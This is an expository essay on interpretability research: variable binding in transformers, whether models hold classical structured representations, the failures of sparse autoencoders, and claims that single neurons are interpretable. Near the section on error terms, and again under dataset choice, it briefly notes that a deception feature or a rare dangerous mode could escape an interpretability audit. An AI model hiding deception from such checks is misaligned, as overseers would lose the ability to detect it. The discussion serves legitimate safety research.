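Matching becomes less precise when there are more than a few pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues, reports experiments on ten binding tasks and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had mostly thought that models retrieve an item by its place in the order of the text. To answer "Who loves pie?" from a long list that includes "Ann loves pie", a model would find the place of the pair containing "pie" and retrieve the name at that place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this method works well near the beginning and end of a text, but that in the middle the signal for a pair's place is spread over neighbouring items.

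The models made up for this with two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism finds Ann through the word "pie", to which she is bound, and a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to "Ann". The models' answers depend on a mixture of all three. An ordinary computer can also have several ways to look something up, but its memory addresses don't become vague in the middle of a list. The blurring counts against classical structure only if it is part of how the model represents the pairs, rather than a limit on memory, which classicists allow for.

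Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how a transformer learns to bind variables. They gave it short programs such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b" and asked for the value of one variable. The model sometimes had to follow a chain of four assignments while ignoring irrelevant ones. It first guessed numbers, then favoured values from early in the program, and eventually learned to follow the chains. Interventions on its activations showed that attention heads were passing relevant information from one position to another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this as using the model's vector space as a form of addressable memory, and call variable binding a cornerstone of symbolic computation.

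This is closer to a classical process than retrieving one fact is, because the model has to apply the same operation repeatedly, each time to the result of the previous step. But the researchers designed the programs to require variable binding, so the result shows that a transformer can learn it without a built-in mechanism, not how often language models use it on ordinary text.

### Representing structure without having it

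The philosopher Colin Klein thinks findings like these can mislead, because representing structure is different from having structured representations. A photograph of a family tree contains all the information in the tree, but you can't add a cousin to the photograph and have software work out the cousin's grandparents. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025) defines a format by the operations one can perform on it and by what those operations leave unchanged. A transformer might represent facts about grammar in a much simpler format than a grammatical tree.

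Klein's argument starts from the transformer's basic operations. If we ignore the rule in most language models that each position can read only earlier ones, shuffling the input vectors just shuffles the output vectors in the same way. The operations treat the vectors as an unordered collection. Word order makes a difference only because the model adds a code for each word's position to its vector, so order is part of what the vectors represent, not of how the model arranges them.

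The rule about reading only earlier positions imposes an order, but it also prevents later words from changing the vectors of earlier ones. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", but its vector is the same in both sentences because the words that show which it is come later. Klein concludes that a transformer's format is probably at most a list, whereas human language requires something richer, such as a tree.

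According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, a published paper argues that language models can represent complex structures but have internal formats that are remarkably simple compared with ours. An earlier paper, which Klein archived as a draft, makes a similar argument. Klein was dissatisfied with the draft but stood by its general argument.

The first part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because a richer format can be built out of a simpler one. A database can store its rows in any order, and programs can still treat the data as a tree if each row has a label showing how it relates to the others. Klein accepts this, as long as the system's operations consistently maintain the richer format. So the dispute depends on what a trained model's operations do, which the basic architecture doesn't determine.

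Klein also admits that later positions could get around the second problem if each one carried information about the whole structure up to that point, but sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. Zhang and McCoy could read the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the single vector at its full stop, which suggests that transformers do it at least on a small scale. But three labelled slots are not a tree, so to answer Klein fully, researchers would have to find a vector that stored clauses inside clauses and show that later layers used the nesting.

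Some evidence of grammatical trees comes from BERT, an older language model in which each position receives information from both earlier and later positions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who applied a fixed linear transformation to BERT's word vectors. The squared distance between two words' vectors then roughly matched the number of steps between the words in a grammatical tree. Klein could accept this result and say that BERT represents trees only in the way that the photograph does. Mallory's test, in *Representation in LLMs*, is to ask which dimensions of variation a system's computations are sensitive to. If nothing in BERT responds to these distances, researchers have found a useful pattern that BERT itself doesn't use.

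### Does the processing respond to form?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* why structured representations would not be enough for genuine inference. A mind could have thoughts with full grammatical structure and still move from one to the next by association, with the structure playing no part. On the account they discuss, the move between thoughts has to happen because of their structure for it to count as inference, and this is the second mark of a classical system.

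Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think at all, think only by association. They cite Klein's distinction and a 2023 study by Gröndahl and colleagues that suggests transformers don't use variable binding. If that claim is meant to cover all transformers, Wu, Geiger and Millière's model is a counterexample. Gottlieb and colleagues' main argument concerns how people can change a model's behaviour through further training or conversation, and doesn't rely on evidence about the model's internals.

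In some of the experiments, the processing clearly depends on how items are arranged. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding IDs, they changed only how the names and countries were grouped. The same difference vectors also worked for many names, as one would expect if the model's method of matching did not depend on who the people were. Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer is similar, but it involves grammatical roles as well as grouping.

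A classical rule also works on structures of any complexity, but the evidence that networks can do this is much weaker. Millière and Buckner distinguish lexical generalisation, which combines familiar words and familiar structures in new ways, from structural generalisation, which requires new structures. On synthetic tests, standard transformers were almost perfect at lexical generalisation but failed almost completely at structural generalisation. For example, they could not handle phrases such as "the cup on the table in the house" when these were nested more deeply than in training. The successful test with "scientist" involved lexical generalisation, so it doesn't show that the model could do any better with new structures.

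The failures are not conclusive either. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that the models had picked up on accidental features of the test's notation. When the researchers removed these features without changing the meanings, performance improved significantly. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it had to work out the rules of each from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new tasks and made mistakes similar to those people make. Critics replied that it still failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than its training had included. Millière and Buckner note that the disagreement is partly about whether to compare networks with an ideal symbol system or with actual people, who are not perfectly systematic.

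On present evidence, trained transformers meet the second mark for shallow structures. They can represent a small set of roles or groupings, assign many different items to them, and process each item according to its role or grouping. Nobody has shown that they do this with one general rule for structures of any depth, and the mixture of retrieval mechanisms suggests that even simple matching doesn't always follow a single rule.

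## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's own units?

Zhang and McCoy chose the roles and fillers themselves before testing whether a network used them. For ordinary text, nobody knows which roles and fillers to choose, so researchers usually train an SAE and treat its latents as the network's units. If a network has units of its own, a good method should find the same ones each time, and together they should account for everything in the activation vectors. We can therefore test a set of latents for uniqueness and completeness.

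SAEs fail both tests to some degree, but there are several possible reasons. SAE training may be a poor way of finding units that exist. The network may have no atoms (features that do not break down into simpler ones). Or it may have atoms but store some of them in a form other than a direction, in which case only the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false.

### Splitting and absorption

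The latents an SAE learns depend on how many it has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an example from Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger SAEs also learn features that smaller ones miss. Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent at all.

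Splitting is weak evidence against atoms, because concepts form hierarchies. A network could have one feature for mathematics and others for algebra and geometry, and a small dictionary might have room only for the general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They did not consider this a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and a researcher might want either the pair or a single latent for the letter.

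They were more worried about a failure they call absorption. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "s". It was active on most of them but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction contained a small component of the direction for starting with "s". It was also about five times as active as the usual "starts with s" latent, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with s" component from it. The model still had the information that "short" starts with "s", but the SAE had moved it to a latent with a different label.

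This happens because of the sparsity term. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features are present at strength 1 whenever the word is "short". Two separate latents would need entries of 1 and 1, which add to 2. A single latent halfway between the two directions needs an entry of only 1.41 and reconstructs the vector equally well. The loss is therefore lower if the general "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

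Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features in perpendicular directions. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the two as described above. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

The invented features were atoms and had their own directions, so absorption is a flaw in the sparse autoencoder, not evidence against either hypothesis about networks. Absorption does make labels unreliable, because a researcher who looks only at the texts that activate a latent most strongly will never see the texts on which it should have been active but wasn't. The label "starts with S" then seems to fit consistently, when an accurate label would have to list exceptions.

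### Nine latents for six features

Smith's example of coloured shapes shows how an SAE can also hide the way a network combines features. Suppose the network represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular vectors of length 1, and represents a red circle by adding *red* and *circle*. One dictionary contains these six vectors. Another contains nine vectors of length 1, one for each combination of colour and shape.

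| | Six-entry dictionary | Nine-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a red circle | *red* 1, *circle* 1 | *red circle* 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the entries | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, but the dictionary of nine combinations has a lower loss because its sparsity term is lower. With ten colours and ten shapes, the network would need 20 features, but the SAE could learn 100 latents.

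The two dictionaries also differ on new combinations. If the SAE's training data contained no blue triangles, it would learn only eight of the nine combinations. No code built from those eight could reproduce *blue* plus *triangle* exactly, because using *red triangle* would add some red, and codes have no negative entries to subtract it. The network could still represent a blue triangle by adding its directions for *blue* and *triangle*, so it would be systematic in this respect even though the dictionary would not be.

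A dictionary of combinations can also suggest structure that a network lacks. A plain sum of colour and shape features doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. For a scene with a red circle and a blue square, the nine-entry dictionary can therefore encode the sum equally sparsely as *red circle* plus *blue square* or as *blue circle* plus *red square*. A researcher who saw either code would naturally conclude that the network had bound each colour to a shape.

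Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real SAEs. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They then inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some insertions reduced the smaller SAE's error because they added information it had been missing. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had no similar latent. Other insertions increased the error because they duplicated latents the smaller SAE already had. Some of the duplicates resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as *blue square* resembles both *blue* and *square*.

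The researchers then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. It described each of the 49,152 latents using about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". To test whether such breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a similarly sized SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

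The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the listed parts don't fully account for the Einstein latent. Absorption may also have produced some of those parts, since a text about Einstein is nearly always about a scientist. The experiment is still good evidence that latents are not atoms, but it isn't evidence against atoms in general. If anything, we would expect parts to recur across thousands of latents if the network had simpler features.

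These parts aren't obviously classical constituents, though. *Scientist* and *Germany* relate to *Einstein* much as *has a handle* relates to CUP in Fodor and Pylyshyn's discussion of microfeatures. The direction for Einstein may physically include a component for Germany, but the components have no arrangement, so they have no syntax for a process to respond to.

### Different seeds, different features

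Before training starts, an SAE's weights are random numbers, and the seed determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired up the latents one to one so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

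SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained with different random seeds on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so a researcher who trains one SAE will miss features that another run would find.

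Longer training increased the overlap, more latents reduced it, and SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity term were more stable than the TopK design. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve. A method with this problem could fail to find the same atoms twice even if the atoms existed. But the result undermines any inference from "an SAE found this latent" to "the network uses this feature". Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a universal list.

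A larger study suggests that the unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in a new training run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

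Unstable latents lay in small subspaces that reappeared from run to run, so they weren't just noise, but each run divided a subspace into different latents. In these cases, the reproducible unit is the whole subspace, and no direction within it is privileged. This is a problem for SAEs and for the view that every feature has its own direction. It would not be a problem for classicism, which doesn't require a constituent to occupy a single dimension.

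### Readable latents in untrained networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how easily its latents can be explained. A language model reads texts that activate a latent, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict where the latent will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The test did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones, even though the random ones had learned nothing.

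The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. But scores fell close to chance when the researchers gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the test doesn't give high scores to everything. Trained and random networks probably score similarly because text already has sparse structure, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure. An SAE can then find a latent for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

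The scores didn't reflect one difference between the latents of trained and random networks. In trained networks, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. In random networks, they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture what a trained network has learned, but that high average scores aren't enough to establish this. The experiment is therefore a reason not to use readable latents as evidence for atoms or the linear representation hypothesis, though it isn't evidence against either.

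### When is a dictionary unique?

If two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Mathematicians have long known conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique, such as when its directions do not overlap too much. But according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers poorly understand whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet these conditions. Many guarantees also assume that sparse features produced the data, which critics of SAEs dispute.

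Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer the most developed defence of atoms in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that the directions are far enough apart for each vector's components to be recovered, and that any K directions can occur together at varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors using fewer than K directions each, and that a dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K for some vectors.

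The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because it requires that every pair of features can occur together, and a single shape can't be both red and blue. Nine combinations can therefore give shorter descriptions than six parts. The requirement is also hard to meet in language, where many features exclude or imply one another. The theorem also assumes that an exact sparse dictionary exists, so it can't establish that networks have one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take the strength of the conclusion as a reason to doubt this assumption.

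They therefore derived predictions and tested them. Under somewhat different assumptions, they proved that a dictionary too small to hold every atom should still recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

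Their theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is big enough. They observed this for text beginning with the letter "a". A small SAE had a latent for the letter, medium-sized ones replaced it with latents for combinations such as "ab" and "ap", and the largest had both kinds. The medium-sized SAEs kept the general latent when they were allowed as many active latents as the largest. On this account, the "ab" latent in a medium-sized SAE is a "molecule" that mixes the direction for "a" with a more specific one. The latents for San Francisco landmarks, which have similar directions in one of Anthropic's SAEs, may also be molecules that share a direction for the city.

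This is evidence that some SAE latents reflect more than accidents of training, and it offers a good explanation of splitting. But 4,096 latents are only 3% of the largest dictionary, and the most common features are the easiest to find repeatedly. Peng and colleagues also did not test the residual stream, where Chanin and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had more absorption. The two sets of results will be hard to reconcile until someone repeats the experiment on the residual stream.

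When concepts form a hierarchy, even this theory determines when each feature is present but doesn't fully determine its direction. Suppose that *pet* is (1, 0), *cat* is (0, 1), and every text about cats is also about pets, giving the vector (1, 1). We could change the direction for *cat* to (−0.5, 1) and raise the entry for *pet* to 1.5 for those texts, and the sum would still be (1, 1). The same latents would be active on the same texts, so their labels wouldn't change, but steering with the new *cat* direction would also reduce *pet*.

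There is also the question of whether a network has enough room for all the features a complete dictionary would need. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between two claims that researchers often run together. One is that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions. The other is that each feature can be read from the vector with a single dot product, as a linear probe does. Suppose there are $m$ possible features and at most $k$ are present at once. Ignoring constants, a sufficient number of dimensions $d$ is

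$$d \approx k \log(m/k) \ \text{ for any method of reading,} \qquad d \approx k^2 \log m \ \text{ for dot products.}$$

In both cases, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a limited number of dimensions is no objection to the strong linear hypothesis. But doubling the number of features present at once requires about twice as many dimensions in the first case and about four times as many in the second. Garg and colleagues proved that the second formula is close to the best possible, and that adding a constant and an activation function to the dot product barely helps.

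An SAE's encoder reads features using dot products, so it could miss some features that are directions, even if a better method could recover them. That would be a limitation of the SAE alone. However, the network's own neurons also start from dot products, so the next layer would have difficulty using such features in a single step.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Uniqueness would not guarantee a complete catalogue, because an SAE never reproduces its input perfectly. The invented SAE in the first section turned (3, 4, 1) into (3, 4, 0.8), an error of (0, 0, 0.2). To measure this error over many vectors, researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the vectors from their average.

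They can also replace the original vector with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the predictions become. To express the damage as a percentage, they compare it with the damage from removing the vector altogether. The percentage depends on whether they remove the vector by replacing it with zeros or with the average vector. The smallest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained preserved 91.5% of the network's performance when compared with zeros, but 87.6% when compared with the average vector.

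Replacing the vector is a better test than measuring the error's size, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstructions harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. If the errors were only noise, they should have done about the same harm. Later work, described in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), found that the difference disappeared when researchers compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation vector to another. SAE errors are therefore less mysterious but can't be dismissed as noise, since they seem to be about as harmful as other changes along directions the network uses.

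Engels and colleagues studied the unexplained part of the activations, which they call dark matter, in two Gemma models and one Llama model. They asked how much of each error vector a linear formula could predict from the original activation vector. If a dictionary had no latent for the third coordinate, its error would always equal that coordinate, and the formula would be exact. If the error depended on whether two other features were present together, a linear formula would fail. Depending on the SAE, linear formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

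With the number of active latents held roughly fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error in the middle layers but left the nonlinear part about the same. In other layers the nonlinear part fell slightly. If the trend in the middle layers continues, adding latents will not produce a complete dictionary. The nonlinear part also harmed the network's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

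The linear part fits easily with the strong linear hypothesis, because it could consist of features the SAE hasn't learned yet or of directions that are active too often for a sparse code. The nonlinear part is harder to explain this way. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. We would expect this if some of the network's information is not stored as a sum of sparse directions. Representations that lie on curves, for instance, could cause both splitting and such errors.

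But the SAE could be producing the nonlinear error itself. Its encoder is nonlinear, and its reconstruction alone predicted half of the variation in the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues tried a more powerful encoder with the same dictionary, the total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. A weak encoder is therefore probably not the main cause, though a badly chosen dictionary could be. Another of their results favours linear features. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear formula should predict its squared length, and for the original activation vectors it did so almost perfectly. So dark matter is strong evidence that current SAEs are incomplete, but only suggestive evidence against the strong linear hypothesis.

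### Error terms in circuits

Researchers who use SAEs to study circuits have to do something about this error, or they would be studying a damaged network. They usually add it back:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

The network then receives its original vector $\mathbf{x}$ and behaves normally, while researchers can still ablate individual latents in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Chanin and colleagues did this in their experiments with "short". Researchers at Anthropic likewise gave the errors their own nodes in the circuit diagram when they traced circuits in language models in 2025.

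Including error nodes makes the contributions in a diagram add up correctly, but part of the total has no label. The diagram may explain an answer well if most of the influence on that answer passes through labelled latents, but if most of it passes through error nodes, the diagram shows little more than where the explanation is missing. Engels and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier components could predict up to about 10% of an SAE's error, so tracing the errors back through the network explains only a small part of them.

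The gap also affects the comparison with classical systems. Guarini requires an implementation to have a complete and precise description. A circuit diagram that needs error nodes does not provide one, even if each of its latents behaves exactly like a symbol. A complete description in other terms may still be possible.

An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing its size to suit the task, and whether SAEs do well on practical tasks is a separate question from whether they find a network's own units. A researcher who finds a latent for some feature can ablate or amplify it and learn from the result, even if other features are missing. But the hope of making AI systems safe by checking every feature depends on having a complete dictionary. If a search finds no latent for deception, the feature may be in the reconstruction error, split among other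 latents, or present only in a dictionary trained with a different seed.

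## Are single neurons already units of meaning?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to have too many unrelated meanings. If they were wrong, they could use neurons instead and avoid many of the problems with SAEs. Neurons don't depend on the random seed used to train an SAE. They also leave no reconstruction error, because an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus at most a constant. The list of neurons in that layer is unique and complete, but whether people can interpret them is an open question.

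In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that single neurons can mostly be treated as units of meaning. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that persuaded many researchers of the opposite. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread their main examples.

### Cats, cars and dogs

The neuron that responds to both cats and cars is 4e:55 in InceptionV1. After looking again at the images that activate it and at its connections, Cammarata concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. According to Sina's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it. We wouldn't expect any of this from the label "cat or car", so "V shape" is a better description and not just a vaguer one.

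The original mistake came partly from a technique called feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The program can add details that aren't needed to activate the neuron. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* explains that InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear in the results. Cammarata made the program stay closer to how real images activate the neuron, and studied which images suppress it most.

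*Zoom In* introduced superposition with the other example, a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, he found that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both dogs and cars. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

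### Fewer neurons, broader concepts

Discrediting these examples doesn't show that networks avoid superposition, so Cammarata also trained new image models. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he kept the size and training data the same but used newer design features, which other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might cover many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

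In a more extreme experiment, he reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Leiphone reports that one of the ten neurons responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others responded to round shapes. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features.

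However, superposition theory doesn't clearly predict a jumble in this case. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks stored extra features only when the features were rare, and otherwise dropped the less important ones. Curves aren't rare, since they appear in most photographs. A layer that had to handle thousands of rare features would be a harder test.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one feature, then related features, then things related to those. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone illustrates this with a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that comes to respond to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the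 flowers and the broccoli would think the network had combined them at random.

One can connect almost any two things with enough steps, so a plausible chain is weak evidence by itself. Watching a neuron acquire its responses during training gives better evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked. But a neuron's history explains why it responds to two things, not what information its activity carries to later layers, which receive only a single number from it. Little is lost if that number is the same for "diy" and "do it yourself", since the two mean the same. When rapeseed and broccoli produce the same number, though, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them, just as they would if the network had combined the two at random.

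### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata's figures for language models count neuron poles instead of whole neurons. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, but neurons in many recent models can be active in either direction. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing $g$ through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u$$

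If SiLU(g) is 2, the activation is 6 when $u$ is 3 and −6 when $u$ is −3. The neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. These two signs, or poles, can have different functions.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. By contrast, in 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In that project, GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and researchers checked how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activity.

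As Sina points out, the two results are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and standards differed. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the newer figure. If each pole responds to one thing but the two things are unrelated, the audit counts two successes, although the neuron has two meanings.

The figures also depend on how many weak activations the researchers include. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether it counts as a *Titanic* neuron or one with several related meanings depends on how high the threshold is set. When Cammarata looked closely at strong activations in some small samples, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. Researchers also have to decide what counts as one thing, such as similar idioms in two languages.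 Tools can misclassify activations too. One classed some of the *Titanic* neuron's activity as unrelated because it considered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide and cares more about why things share a neuron.

### Can researchers ignore weak activations?

A high threshold is reasonable if weak activations barely affect what the model does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

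They also traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. But they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Their analysis of modes includes baselines with random directions, which matter because Heap and colleagues found that even an untrained network can yield readable latents.

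Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Prediction.** A model that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had caused, measured against the most that such a method could repair.
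- **Writing new text.** Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, since the description "mentions Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also responded to other things. Sina reports a harder test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which agents wrote some texts that should activate the neuron and others that were similar in meaning but shouldn't. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. So the descriptions are fairly specific, though they still miss a good deal.

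The sparsity result looks less impressive in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The companion paper also left one expert untouched because it is active for every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire team's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though a better way of choosing neurons reduces this to 12%. Neurons are still sparse by this measure, but explaining a single prediction by a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

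The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted interpretability to help them anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text might fail there. A model could have a dangerous mode that is as rare as the harmless tornado mode.

### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

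Superposition might be the right explanation for the residual stream even if it is the wrong one for neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects transformers close to full capacity to use something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs much more compression. For example, according to inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a stream with only a few thousand dimensions.

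Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. *Circuits in Superposition 2: Now with Less Wrong Math*, which she worked on, explains how the noise builds up. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, which pass them back to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. This problem doesn't arise in a toy model with only one computing layer, so such a model may make superposition look easier than it is. Linsefors adds that VPD, a method for breaking down a network's weights, found fewer active components in MLPs than there were neurons, whereas we would expect more if neurons were in superposition.

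Neurons can in principle compute in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer MLP that takes $m$ features and detects, for every pair, whether both are present. The network needs only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 times as many features, it would have to check about a million times as many pairs but would need only about 100 times as many neurons. However, Hänni and colleagues designed this network by hand, and training might not find such a solution. One trained toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the training targets, and the advantage vanished without the mixing.

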